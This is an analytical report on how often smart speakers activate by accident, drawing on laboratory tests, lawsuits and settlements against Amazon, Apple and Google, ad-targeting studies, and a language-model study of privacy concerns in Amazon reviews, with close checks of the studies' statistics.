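Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, tested a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, four Echo Dots from two generations, and the Invoke, a speaker with Microsoft's assistant Cortana. They played the speakers 134 hours of Netflix shows containing just over a million words, twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where the Invoke wasn't on sale.

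The researchers looked for activations by filming the speakers' lights, measuring at the router how much data each speaker sent, and checking the activity logs that Amazon and Google provide to customers. They counted an activation as accidental if the subtitles within 20 seconds of it did not contain the wake word.

In the American tests, 54 different moments in the shows woke the Invoke, 53 woke the older Echo Dot when its wake word was "Echo", and 51 woke the HomePod. Each show was played twice, and a moment that woke a speaker both times counts once. A single play therefore woke the Invoke between 27 and 54 times on average, or once every two and a half to five hours.

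The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 0.95 accidental activations an hour, which is the worst result for any pairing of speaker and show. It is based on only about ten activations of the older Echo Dot, with the wake word "Echo", during eleven hours of the teenage drama *Riverdale*. The newer Echo Dot, with the wake word "Alexa", had 0.18 an hour in its worst show.

Many customers will have read that smart speakers could activate by mistake up to 19 times a day, a figure reported in TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident*. The figure came from preliminary findings, which Dubois and colleagues replaced after improving their analysis. The final paper gives no daily rate, but at the Invoke's overall rate, four hours of television a day would cause one or two accidental activations.

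On every speaker, at least half of the accidental activations ended within about four seconds. But a tenth of the HomePod's lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to catch a sentence or two of a private conversation. The researchers timed how long each speaker's light stayed on and assumed that the speaker was active for that whole time.

Some of the triggers sound like the wake word, such as "head coach" for "Echo" and "Hey, Charity" for "Hey Siri", but the researchers could find no resemblance in many others. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused the most accidental activations per word. Mumbled or heavily accented speech also seemed to cause them, so people who speak English with a strong accent may have more unwanted recordings than the average owner.

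Most of the moments that activated a speaker did so in fewer than a quarter of the repeated tests. A customer who repeats a sentence to find out what happened will therefore usually get no reaction. Random errors near the detector's threshold would produce this pattern, but it could look like spying to the customer.

### Different results in Bochum

*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* reports a similar test by researchers in Bochum, Germany. They put 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and attached a light sensor to each. They played 13 sets of recordings, each about 24 hours long, including sitcoms, news, audiobooks and dinner parties. They played each set twice, replayed every suspected trigger ten times, and kept only those that woke the speaker again.

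The table gives the number of different triggers per 100 hours of audio in each laboratory. Dubois and colleagues state exact totals for only three of these wake words.

| Wake word | American tests | Bochum tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 40 | 63 |
| Alexa | – | 32 |
| Computer | – | 26 |
| Amazon | – | 21 |
| Echo | 40 (older Echo Dot) | 14 (newer Echo Dot) |
| OK Google / Hey Google | – | 7 |
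| Hey Siri | 38 | 3 |

The laboratories' results differ most for Apple. The HomePod did almost as badly as the Invoke in the American tests, but in the Bochum tests it had the lowest rate of any speaker with an English wake word.

Part of the difference comes from the Bochum team's stricter rule. If a sound wakes a speaker one time in ten, the chance that it fails in all ten replays is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the team would then have discarded it. This rule can't account for a thirteenfold gap by itself. The two teams also used different programmes and probably different software versions, and Dubois and colleagues counted "Siri" without "Hey" as an accident. All the main brands activated accidentally in the tests, but the results don't support a ranking that shoppers could rely on.

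The Bochum researchers also found that a second check in the cloud rejected roughly half of the false triggers, depending on the wake word. In those cases an Echo uploaded only one or two seconds of sound. If the cloud also accepted the trigger, the upload could last ten seconds or more. Microsoft's cloud check was much better than the others and let through only 8 of 197 false triggers, which made up for a detector that was set off more often than any other.

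### Whether any speaker recorded all day

For the Echo Dots and the Google Home Mini, the camera footage matched the customer logs for at least 96% of accidental activations. Dubois and colleagues found one log entry for which the camera had recorded no light. They also found four activations missing from the logs, three of which had network traffic that looked like audio. Customers therefore can't assume that the log is complete, but the researchers considered such cases too rare to suggest that the companies were secretly recording.

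The traffic measurements are less conclusive. The speakers encrypt what they send, so the researchers had to infer the presence of audio from the amount of data. They set a threshold halfway between the largest peak from an idle speaker and the smallest peak from an active one. For the Echo Dots this was

(8.9 + 15.5) ÷ 2 = 12.2 kilobytes per second

Compressed speech can need much less than that, so a speaker that sent it continuously at a low rate could have stayed below the threshold. The method failed for the HomePod because its traffic had larger peaks when idle than when sending recordings.

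The Bochum researchers broke into the software of a first-generation Echo, extracted its encryption keys and read what it sent. The Echo transmitted sound from the microphone only while its light was on. Its wake-word detector gave each sound a score from 0 to 1, and an upload started if the score was above 0.57, or above 0.43 if the Echo was playing music or in a call. The Echo sent no audio for near misses, which scored between 0.1 and the threshold.

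The researchers could not decrypt the other speakers' traffic, but its timing suggested that the lights were reliable on all of them except Xiaomi's. That Chinese smart speaker seemed to upload sounds that resembled its wake word to be checked again, without turning on its light. A customer who accused it of recording secretly would have been partly right, although it did not record all day.

Dubois and colleagues mention a bug that made the Google Home Mini send audio to Google's servers continuously. Anyone who wrote "it records everything" about an affected speaker was right.

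The two teams tested a small number of devices, mostly in 2019 and 2020. Their tests can't rule out that a company records a few chosen customers, or that a later update changed how a speaker behaves. But a company that recorded everybody all day would have to hide a great deal of traffic from anyone who monitored their router, and the Echo that the Bochum team opened up was not doing this.

### How often it happens at home

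Laboratory tests expose speakers to continuous talk, which is rare in homes. Evidence from a lawsuit against Amazon over Alexa gives an idea of how often accidental activations happen in ordinary homes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the plaintiffs pointed to hundreds of millions of "false wakes" since Alexa's introduction, or one to three per device per month.

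The order also explains where such a rate could come from. An Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the wake word, which is nearly once a second, day and night. It wrongly decides that it has about once in a million decisions:

2,400,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false wakes a month

That is about 29 a year. Amazon called false wakes "exceedingly rare" internally but decided not to tell the public they were "very rare", because most people would eventually experience one. False wakes can be rare and still affect most people, because the error rate per decision is tiny but the device makes millions of decisions a month.

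The rate is much lower than the laboratory results would suggest. In Bochum, the Echo Dot set to "Alexa" would have produced 2.4 accidental activations in only 7.5 to 15 hours of audio. The difference could arise because many real speakers stand in quiet rooms, and Amazon may have improved its detector since 2020. It is also unclear from the order how Amazon recognises a false wake, and if it misses some, the true rate is higher. But the plaintiffs had a strong incentive to present the highest figure they could support, so the average is unlikely to be skewed in Amazon's favour.

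*Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) describes software that tries to catch accidental activations after the assistant has turned the speech into text. The developers tested it on 3,667 activations of a commercial assistant, of which people had labelled 1,309 (36%) as unintentional. This figure isn't an estimate of what share of a smart speaker's activations are accidental, because the developers don't explain how they chose the activations and may have added accidental ones to have enough for the test.

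### Adverts after commands and adverts after conversations

Researchers have found good evidence that the commands people deliberately speak to a device influence adverts. Many customers believe something different, that their speaker overhears them talking about a product and then helps to show them adverts for it.

Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, set up ten Echos, each with a new Amazon account. Nine had fictional owners with different interests, such as fashion, pets or dating. On each of these, the researchers used a computer voice to run up to 50 Alexa apps related to the owner's interest. They ran no apps on the tenth, which was the control. They then visited the same websites with a browser logged in to each account and recorded how much advertisers offered to pay to show that user an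 advert.

Advertisers bid significantly more for six of the nine invented owners than for the control. The median bid for the pet lover was about five times as high. The researchers also calculated an effect size, which is easier to interpret:

r = P(the pet lover's bid is higher) − P(the control's bid is higher) = 0.43

Leaving ties aside, if someone picked one bid at random for each, the pet lover's would be higher about 71% of the time.

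The paper's summary gives a figure of bids up to 30 times as high, which compares the highest bids for the health and fitness owner with the control's average. Overall, this owner's bids were not significantly higher than the control's. The smaller differences are better evidence because they don't depend on a few extreme bids.

Amazon's own records support this. When the researchers asked for the data on each account, Amazon had listed the fashion owner as interested in fashion and beauty products, and the owner of the smart home apps as interested in pet supplies. At the time, Amazon's policies did not clearly state that it used conversations with Alexa to target adverts. It added this to its help pages after the researchers published their findings. Some customers had therefore correctly suspected a connection between Alexa and their adverts before Amazon clearly disclosed it.

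Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Privacy*, extended this to other assistants. Over 20 months, they put 24,530 questions and commands to Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri, again using accounts with invented owners, and then requested the companies' data. Google and Amazon had attached labels such as "high income" or an interest in fashion to some of the accounts, but Apple had attached none. Google had also labelled some accounts that nobody had used, so a profile can contain guesses unrelated to what anyone said.

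Neither team tested whether talk without a wake word affects adverts. They could have played conversations about cat food near one speaker and about something else near an identical one, then compared the adverts. The YouTube presenter who talked about Swedish Fish for an evening tried something similar, but without a second speaker for comparison.

An accidental recording of a conversation could in principle be used to collect data about the owner's interests. But a few activations a month could explain very few of the adverts that people find suspicious. Chance could explain more. Suppose a family mentions 100 products a week, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in an advert that week for unrelated reasons. The family can expect one striking match a week on average, and will probably forget the other products. People also search online for things they have just discussed, which gives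 advertisers a much easier way to learn about their interests.

### The government's case against Amazon

In 2023 the American government accused Amazon of keeping Alexa recordings for too long and failing to delete them properly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely by default since at least May 2018. It had also told users that they could delete recordings and location data, but had sometimes kept the data without telling them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that worked on the case, alleged in its summary that Amazon deleted files from some databases but kept them in others, where it could still use them.

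Amazon settled for $25 million. It also had to delete children's profiles that had gone unused for 18 months, unless a parent objected, and to honour requests for deletion. The head of the FTC's consumer bureau spoke of "Amazon's history of misleading parents" as fact, but because Amazon settled, the government never had to prove it at trial.

The settlement concerns the government's objection to what Amazon did with children's recordings after they were made, not accidental activation. A child who asks Alexa for a song is using the speaker as intended. Customers who cite the penalty as proof that the Echo is always recording are therefore mistaken. The penalty better supports the complaint that Amazon keeps the recordings.

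### Settlements over Siri and Google Assistant

The class action against Apple began in 2019, after press reports that staff were listening to recordings. The plaintiffs alleged that Siri recorded people who had not activated it and that Apple disclosed private conversations to others. Some plaintiffs believed they had seen adverts for products after merely talking about them. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement that became public in January 2025, but denied wrongdoing. The claim about adverts therefore never went to trial, and the payment is not evidence that Siri caused them.

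Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a similar allegation, that its assistant recorded people who never said "Hey Google". Owners had until 27 August 2026 to claim a share (Weaver, 2026, *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here*). The settlement still needed a judge's final approval, with a hearing set for 1 October. *Google Assistant $68M Settlement* (Levine, 2026) gives an early estimate of $32 to $80 per device.

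Companies settle weak cases as well as strong ones. A company that expects to spend $30 million on lawyers and sees a 5% chance of losing $1 billion would save money by paying $68 million, since

$30 million + 0.05 × $1 billion = $80 million

These figures are invented, but they show why the size of a settlement is poor evidence of what the device did. In Google's case, the laboratory tests are much better evidence that accidental recordings happened.

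### The case that Amazon did not settle

The Alexa lawsuit began in June 2021. The plaintiffs alleged that Amazon deliberately designed Alexa to have false wakes so that the company could collect recordings to train its software, Biometric Update reported. Amazon denied wrongdoing and said it had built in safeguards against accidental activation.

In July 2025 the judge, Robert Lasnik, allowed registered Alexa users to sue as a class under Washington state's consumer protection law. He did not let people who lived with an Alexa device registered to somebody else form classes to claim damages under state wiretapping laws. They had offered no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025).

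On 31 March 2026 Lasnik, of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, rejected the consumer protection claims. He accepted much of what worried customers say about the device, including that false wakes happen and that Amazon kept and used the recordings. But he reasoned that a company doesn't deceive people under this law by doing what its policies describe. Amazon had told customers about false wakes when they registered, and since 2014 its help pages had mentioned the short stretch of audio before the wake word.

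Lasnik assumed, for the sake of argument, that Amazon had misled people about what it did with false wakes before 2019 and about whether it deleted recordings and transcripts on request. The claims still failed, because no plaintiff had tried to delete a recording or shown that they had read the statements. Amazon also showed that its staff had not listened to any of the false wakes from the plaintiffs' accounts.

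Judge Lasnik considered what information was available to customers rather than what they knew. Almost half of the owners in Malkin and colleagues' survey had not known that their recordings were stored. This lack of awareness helps to explain why reviewers felt deceived even though, in the judge's view, the company had not deceived them.

Part of the case survived. When someone deliberately speaks to Alexa, Amazon is a party to the conversation, so recording it doesn't break the federal wiretapping law. MLex's *Amazon fails to fully avoid US wiretapping case over Alexa recordings* (2026) reports that Lasnik did not extend this to false wakes. He did not decide whether Amazon intercepted those conversations intentionally, or whether people living with an Alexa device should have known it might record them. Top Class Actions (2026) reported that only some of the unregistered users could continue,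 and only with individual claims.

It is hard to tell whether companies intended these recordings. Amazon chose a threshold knowing that about one decision in a million would be wrong, and it had a use for the resulting recordings. But it also added a second check in the cloud that stops many of them, and Dubois and colleagues found no sign that any company caused accidental activations on purpose. Benefiting from an error is weak evidence that a company planned it, though a company that can predict millions of unwanted recordings a month can't claim they were unexpected.

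In April, the users asked Lasnik to reinstate their class claims, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence about what Amazon disclosed (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Alexa Users Seek To Revive Class Deception Claims*). Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, the latest step listed in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2021). The case had produced no payment to users by then.

An earlier class action over adverts, *Gray v. Amazon*, had failed on similar grounds. The judge dismissed it in 2023 because Amazon's policies allowed it to use voice data for advertising, and an appeals court agreed in 2024. The dismissal is therefore not evidence that Amazon avoids using what people say to Alexa for advertising.

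### Why lawsuits do not measure worry

The largest sums and most of the rulings in these cases date from 2023 onwards, but that timing depends on the courts and does not show that concern has grown. The Alexa case took almost five years to get from the first filing to the main ruling, so a headline from 2026 can be about a complaint from 2021 or earlier.

The number of people in a class action is no better as a measure of worry. Amazon complained that the judge had included every registered Alexa user who may have had a conversation recorded, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025). Such a class includes owners who never thought about the microphone. Lasnik's rejection of the class's claims also does not show that anyone's opinion of Alexa changed.

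Filing a claim takes some action, but a payment of $32 or more for a speaker they already own gives people a good reason to file whether or not they mind being overheard. Claims also arrive only while a settlement is open, so their timing doesn't show how worry changed. A graph of claims against Google would show none in 2025, a burst in the summer of 2026 and none after 27 August.

Lawyers also choose products and places where the law offers large damages. In October 2026 a Californian filed a proposed class action alleging that Meta's AI glasses recorded conversations when nobody had said "Hey Meta". The suit seeks $5,000 for each violation (Levine, 2026, *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit*), and Meta says the issue has been resolved. An equally worried owner in a country that doesn't offer such damages would have much less reason to sue.

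Complaints to regulators would be a better measure if officials sorted them by subject and year. The Justice Department didn't say how many customers had complained when it announced the 2023 settlement. As with reviews, researchers would have to adjust for the growing number of speakers in use. The count would also miss most mildly annoyed customers, who are more likely to unplug the speaker or write a review than to contact a regulator.

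### Which allegations hold up

The evidence is strongest for the less dramatic complaints. Two complaints in the table are only partly supported. The claim about deletion relies on the government's untested allegations and on an assumption that Lasnik made for the sake of argument. Amazon does, however, keep some transcripts after discarding the audio. The claim about recording without a light is true of Xiaomi's speaker and perhaps of one or two other cases.

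| What customers allege | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The microphone is always on | Supported | The companies say so, and an Echo checks for its wake word about once a second |
| It records when nobody said the wake word | Supported | Both laboratory tests and the Alexa case |
| The company keeps accidental recordings | Supported for Amazon | Amazon's help pages and the Alexa case |
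| Staff can hear them | Supported, for a small share | The 2019 press reports and the companies' replies |
| What I ask Alexa affects my adverts | Supported | Tests with invented owners, and Amazon's later disclosure |
| Recordings survive after I delete them | Partly supported | The 2023 government case, which Amazon settled |
| It records without showing a light | Partly supported | Xiaomi's speaker in Bochum |
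| It shows me adverts for things I only talked about | Unsupported | Neither advertising study tested it |
| The company causes accidental recordings on purpose | Unsupported | An allegation in the Alexa case, with no sign of it in the American tests |
| It records everything, all day | Unsupported, apart from a faulty Google Home Mini | Both laboratory tests, and the decrypted traffic of one Echo |

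## Counting concerns with a language model in Amazon reviews up to May 2023

Customers who complain that a smart speaker records by accident are usually right, but to find out whether such complaints have become more common, researchers need to apply one method to several years of reviews. Protick and colleagues have come closest to doing this. They trained a language model, software that can read a text and answer questions about it, to find privacy and security concerns in 91,149 Amazon reviews of smart speakers, security cameras and fitness trackers. It flagged 847 of the 32,069 speaker reviews, or 2.64%. The number of speaker reviews about surveillance stayed roughly level over about five years.

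The paper appeared in 2026, but the researchers collected the reviews in May 2023, so the results don't cover anything later. Two of the four researchers, Sai Teja Peddinti and Nina Taft, work at Google, which sells smart speakers. The researchers criticize the industry for limited progress, but they mask most brand names in the reviews they quote and give no figures by brand, so readers can't compare Google's speakers with Amazon's.

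### Which reviews they collected

The researchers searched amazon.com for each type of device and took the products on the first page of results, which gave them 24 speakers, 28 cameras and 23 fitness trackers. (The paper calls these 75 "vendors", but they must be products, because it also says that two to four manufacturers dominate each type.) A program then copied the text, date and star rating of each review.

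The study collected 127,821 reviews. The researchers removed 551 empty ones, 12,887 that weren't in English and 22,634 duplicates, and later moved about 600 into their training data.

Removing the duplicates may have raised the concern share. If the program had copied the same review twice, one copy had to go. But if the researchers treated any two reviews with the same text as duplicates, they also threw out many separate customers who had each written "Love it!", and such reviews rarely raise a concern. The paper doesn't explain which rule they used. Duplicates made up a fifth of the English reviews. If speakers lost that fraction too, and none of the lost reviews raised a concern, the share before the removal would have been about

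2.64% × 0.8 = 2.1%

### Teaching the model what a concern is

Most of the training labels came from an earlier study led by Protick, *Unveiling Users’ Security and Privacy Concerns Regarding Smart Home IoT Products* (2024). Its researchers searched reviews on Amazon's American, British and Indian sites for keywords, and people then read and labelled the results. The researchers found that, for all three types of device, a larger share of reviews raised concerns in the United States than in Britain, so the 2.64% from the American site may be too high for British customers.

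For the new study, one researcher converted the old labels into a format for training a language model, and added reviews without a concern until there were as many as reviews with one. The team trained the model on about 80% of the resulting 2,454 reviews and kept 490 for testing.

They started with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT. For each review, the model had to answer whether the text explicitly mentioned a privacy or security concern, explain its answer, and list the specific concerns. During training it also saw two labelled examples. One was the most similar review in the training set, and the other was the most similar review with the opposite answer. To find them, software turned each review into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning and compared the lists:

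similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the lists for two reviews, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. Two reviews about hacked cameras would score close to 1. Pairing a review with a similar one that has the opposite label shows the model where the boundary between the two groups lies.

The training labels define a concern broadly. In one example, a camera owner complains that the company moved recorded clips behind a subscription. The owner mentions no hacker, leak or unwanted viewer, but the label is "Yes", partly because the subscription limits access to "security features". Many people would call that a complaint about price. The training data also include a concern that the researchers summarised as unauthorised listening "in a joking tone", so at least some jokes about spying count as concerns.

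### Keyword dictionaries on the same test

The researchers used the 490 test reviews to compare their classifier with older methods, including several keyword dictionaries. One dictionary came from Fruchter and Liccardi, and another from *Examining Consumer Reviews to Understand Security and Privacy Issues* (Vetrivel, van Harten and colleagues, 2023), a study of devices with well-known security and privacy problems.

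| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MIT dictionary (2018) | 95.0% | 62.4% |
| Dictionary for cameras, routers and other home devices (2023) | 86.9% | 67.8% |
| Dictionary from the study that supplied the labels (2024) | 98.9% | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo without the extra training | 83.4% | 96.0% |
| The trained classifier | 97.6% | 98.0% |

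In the first measurement of how many concern reviews the MIT dictionary misses, it missed 92 of 245. Some misses were inevitable because the dictionary doesn't include "listen" or "record".

The precision figures are much less useful, because half of the test reviews raised a concern, while in real life only a few in a hundred do. The MIT dictionary found 153 of the 245 concern reviews and wrongly flagged 8 of the 245 others, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. In 1,000 ordinary reviews, of which 25 raise a concern, the same error rates would produce

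25 × 0.624 ≈ 16 real hits and 975 × 0.033 ≈ 32 false ones

Precision would drop from 95% to about a third, even though the dictionary had not changed. When the researchers tested the dictionaries on 300 randomly chosen reviews, every dictionary had a precision below 20% and a recall below 50%. A third of those reviews were about security cameras, where the word "security" is hard to avoid, so the dictionaries would probably do better on reviews of speakers alone.

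The classifier's 98% recall may not extend to complaints that no keyword would catch. If people found the original concern reviews through a keyword search, the test contains few such complaints. Oddly, though, the 2024 dictionary found only 73% of the reviews that its own search supposedly selected. The paper doesn't discuss this discrepancy, but perhaps some of the reviews came from elsewhere, or the comparison applied the dictionary differently.

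### An accuracy check with eight concern reviews

The classifier's scores of almost 98% also come from the half-and-half test, in which it wrongly flagged 6 of the 245 reviews without a concern. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 760 of the roughly 31,000 speaker reviews without a concern, nearly as many as the 847 reviews it flagged in total.

Fortunately, the classifier did better on ordinary reviews. The researchers took 100 at random for each type of device and labelled the 300 by hand. Eight raised a concern. The classifier found seven of them, missed one and raised two false alarms:

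- precision = 7 ÷ (7 + 2) = 78%
- recall = 7 ÷ (7 + 1) = 88%

The paper instead reports a precision of 88.7% and a recall of 93.4% for this check. Both figures average the classifier's performance on reviews with a privacy concern and reviews without one. Reviews without a concern, such as "great sound", are easy for nearly any method to classify, so including them in the average makes the result look better.

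Correcting the speaker figure with the rates for concern reviews gives

2.64% × 0.778 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

The correction depends on very few reviews. It multiplies by 8/9 because the check had eight real concern reviews and the classifier flagged nine. If the classifier had missed one more, the ratio would have been 9/9, which means no correction. With one more false alarm, it would have been 8/10, and the estimated concern share would have been 2.1%. With samples this small, the true precision could plausibly be from 40% to 97% and the true recall from 47% to almost 100%. Combining the extremes gives a concern share between 1.1% and 5.4%.

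Using one precision for all three devices is also questionable. Where concerns are rare, false alarms make up a larger part of what the classifier flags. It is safer to assume that the false-alarm rate is the same everywhere. In the check it was 2 out of 292, or 0.68%, and

concern share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For speakers this gives (2.64% − 0.68%) ÷ (87.5% − 0.68%), again about 2.3%. For cameras it gives 10.8%, slightly more than the classifier's figure.

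The 300 reviews may also have been unrepresentative by chance. At the rates found in the full collection, the classifier would be expected to flag about 15 of them, and it would flag nine or fewer by chance less than one time in ten. Reading another 2,000 speaker reviews by hand would have settled the question much better than any further improvement to the model.

The researchers also tried the classifier on Reddit posts about virtual reality headsets, which it had not been trained on. Its labels matched those of two human readers on 49 of 50 posts. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the 50 came from all the posts or only from those the classifier had flagged, so the result can't replace the missing check on speaker reviews.

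### Speakers compared with cameras and fitness trackers

The average ratings in the table below come from the paper's counts of reviews by number of stars.

| Device | Reviews | Concern reviews | Concern share | Average stars with a concern | Average stars without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness trackers | 23,894 | 505 | 2.11% | 2.35 | 3.54 |
| Smart speakers | 32,069 | 847 | 2.64% | 3.88 | 4.31 |
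| Security cameras | 35,186 | 3,544 | 10.07% | 3.08 | 4.00 |

Camera owners raised concerns almost four times as often as speaker owners. The gap is far too large to come from chance or the classifier's known errors. It fits the MIT finding that the Echo Show, which has a camera, attracted many more privacy words than speakers without one.

But the generous labels probably account for part of it. Cameras are meant to provide security, so when one fails, its owner has a kind of "security" problem that a speaker owner can't have. Usability, the third most common theme in the camera reviews, includes slow video and being unable to switch off alerts from a single camera. The paper doesn't show how many camera reviews would have remained if the researchers had counted only fears about who was watching.

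Earlier researchers found lower figures for the same kinds of device. Protick and colleagues cite 5.9% for cameras from Vetrivel and colleagues and 0.14% for trackers from another keyword study. They attribute their higher figures to their classifier's better recall. For trackers, this plausibly explains part of the difference, because the keyword study's dictionary found only 12% of the concern reviews in the half-and-half test. Dividing 0.14% by 0.12 gives about 1.2%, which still leaves a gap of almost one percentage point that differences in products, years and definitions would have to explain.

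The shares for smart speakers and trackers are close, but the complaints differ. Surveillance was the leading theme for speakers and only the tenth for trackers, whose owners worried more about stolen card details and embarrassing notifications. One complained that she couldn't stop her tracker from displaying the day of her menstrual cycle.

### What the speaker owners complained about

A second model sorted the concerns into 28 themes. Three specialists had created the themes by merging eight existing classifications of security and privacy problems. The researchers matched 1,200 specific concerns to these themes by hand, trained the model on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. About 97% of the themes the model assigned were correct, and it assigned about 96% of the themes it should have.

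The paper describes surveillance as "comprising 17%" of the speaker reviews, but that figure is a share of theme labels, and each concern review received 3.4 labels on average. The table lists the number of reviews for ten of the themes, with more useful shares calculated from those numbers.

| Theme | Speaker reviews | Share of theme labels | Share of concern reviews | Share of all speaker reviews |
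|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 501 | 17.3% | 59% | 1.56% |
| Authentication | 302 | 10.4% | 36% | 0.94% |
| Authorisation | 288 | 10.0% | 34% | 0.90% |
| Access control | 232 | 8.0% | 27% | 0.72% |
| Privacy controls | 218 | 7.5% | 26% | 0.68% |
| Data security and theft | 212 | 7.3% | 25% | 0.66% |
| Data collection | 137 | 4.7% | 16% | 0.43% |
| Trust and transparency | 117 | 4.0% | 14% | 0.36% |
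| Policies and law | 70 | 2.4% | 8% | 0.22% |
| Personalised advertising | 64 | 2.2% | 8% | 0.20% |

So about 59% of the speaker owners who raised any concern raised surveillance, which is more than three times what the 17% suggests. They were still only about one in 64 of all the speaker reviewers. (This assumes that the count is of reviews, as the paper states. If a review with two separate surveillance complaints counted twice, the true number is below 501.)

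Surveillance is also a wider category than listening. In the training examples, the phrase "privacy violation" alone is labeled as surveillance, so a reviewer who wrote only that the speaker violated their privacy would probably be counted. A complaint about listening could also appear under data collection, consent or advertising. The count of 501 is the best available estimate of how many reviewers worried about being overheard, but nobody has read the reviews to check it.

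According to Protick and colleagues, many of these reviewers feared that the speaker recorded conversations continuously and passed them to the manufacturer, the government or others. Unexpected activations made the fear worse. One reviewer wrote, "You can believe the stories you hear about [PRODUCT] listening". This reviewer had unplugged the speaker after seeing adverts for something they had talked about. The researchers did not check whether such beliefs were correct.

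The next two themes, authentication and authorisation, concern who can get into an account and have little to do with microphones. The reviews describe scammers posing as customer support. One customer let a "pop up virtual assistant" take control of their computer while setting up the speaker, and two days later received eight calls about fraudulent charges. Reporting only the total of 847 would have grouped this customer with people who feared eavesdropping.

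Other speaker owners found their accounts accidentally linked to those of relatives or roommates. One bought an Echo for their mother, who used her own account, and discovered that each of them could see what the other had asked Alexa. Another couldn't separate a speaker from a roommate's, and the roommate's friend kept "coming in on me" through Drop In. Protick and colleagues believe they are the first to report this kind of link. It leaks what people say to a speaker, even though the speaker works normally and nobody at the company is listening.

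Some reviewers objected to company policies they had found in the small print. One complained that police could obtain data if they "simply fill out a form with Amazon". Another had learned that their speaker would share their internet connection with people nearby, and wrote that the company should have told them. The reviewer probably meant Amazon's Sidewalk network.

### Star ratings and abandoned speakers

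Of the 847 speaker owners who raised a concern, 604 (71%) gave four or five stars, compared with 83% of the other speaker reviewers. The lower the rating, the more likely the reviewer was to mention a concern.

| Stars | Speaker reviews | Concern reviews | Concern share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 92 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 1,227 | 51 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 2,537 | 100 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 6,647 | 226 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 19,850 | 378 | 1.9% |

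Researchers who collected only one-star reviews would have found that 5.1% raised a concern, nearly double the overall share. The Arizona State study reported that privacy concerns appeared mainly in negative reviews, which it defined as those with one to three stars. By that definition, negative speaker reviews in the table were about twice as likely as positive ones to raise a concern (4.4% against 2.3%). Most of the reviews that raised a concern were still positive, because most reviews are positive.

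Protick and colleagues describe the relationship between concerns and ratings as "no correlation" for speakers, because the correlation coefficient is only −0.06. This understates the difference. The coefficient they used depends on how common concern reviews are as well as on how much lower their ratings are:

r = (average with a concern − average without) ÷ s × √(p × (1 − p))

Here s is the spread of the ratings (about 1.13 stars) and p is the share of reviews that raise a concern. Because p is 2.64%, the last factor is only 0.16, which makes r small for almost any gap in ratings. If half of the reviews raised a concern and the gap stayed at 0.42 stars, r would be about −0.19, the value the paper gives for cameras and calls a low correlation.

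A gap of 0.42 stars is still much smaller than the 0.92 for cameras and 1.19 for trackers. Speaker owners may tolerate a live microphone in a device they like, while a tracker owner who reports strange charges on a debit card has a more urgent complaint. The ratings can't show that the concern itself lowered anyone's score, because someone whose speaker keeps failing may also be more likely to criticize its privacy.

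The researchers used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5, to search all 4,896 concern reviews for customers who had stopped using, replaced or uninstalled a product. After checking its answers by hand, they kept 321 reviews, or 6.6%. They include one from the speaker owner who unplugged the device over adverts, and one from a customer who returned a device because it requested "complete access to everything on my phone". Surveillance was among the most common reasons for giving up a product.

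The paper doesn't give a separate figure for speakers or include a comparison group. Customers return devices for many reasons, and perhaps 6.6% of those who complained about sound quality or weak Wi-Fi also gave up their devices. The researchers believe their count is too low, which seems right, since most people write a review soon after buying and would have to come back to add that they had later stopped using the product.

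### Why 2.04% and 2.64% do not show a rise

The MIT study flagged 2.04% of reviews up to the start of 2018, and the new classifier flagged 2.64% of reviews from 2018 to 2023, a rate 29% higher. Because the two studies used different methods, this difference doesn't establish that concern grew. Protick and colleagues present the 29% as extra reviews that a better method can find, but that assumes concern was equally common in both collections.

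The 2.04% first needs correcting for the dictionary's errors. With the recall from the half-and-half test, the true share in the MIT collection would be

2.04% × precision ÷ 0.624

If every flagged review in the earlier collection raised a concern, the concern share was 3.3%, and it fell to the corrected 2.3% in the later collection. If only half of them did, the share was 1.6%, and it rose. The two collections have the same share if about 72% of the flagged reviews raised a concern. The actual percentage is unknown, so the comparison can't show whether concern rose or fell.

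The two teams also collected reviews from different places. The MIT reviews came from four shops, and Amazon's customers used privacy words more often than Best Buy's. Taking only the Amazon reviews in the MIT table, and weighting each device by its number of reviews, gives

(3,392 × 2.4% + 65,503 × 2.6% + 4,202 × 7.4%) ÷ 73,097 = 2.9%

That is higher than 2.64%, partly because the MIT paper's table gives higher figures than its text. Scaling the table's figure down to match the text gives about 2.2%. Limiting the comparison to one shop can therefore turn an apparent rise into a fall, depending on which MIT figures one trusts.

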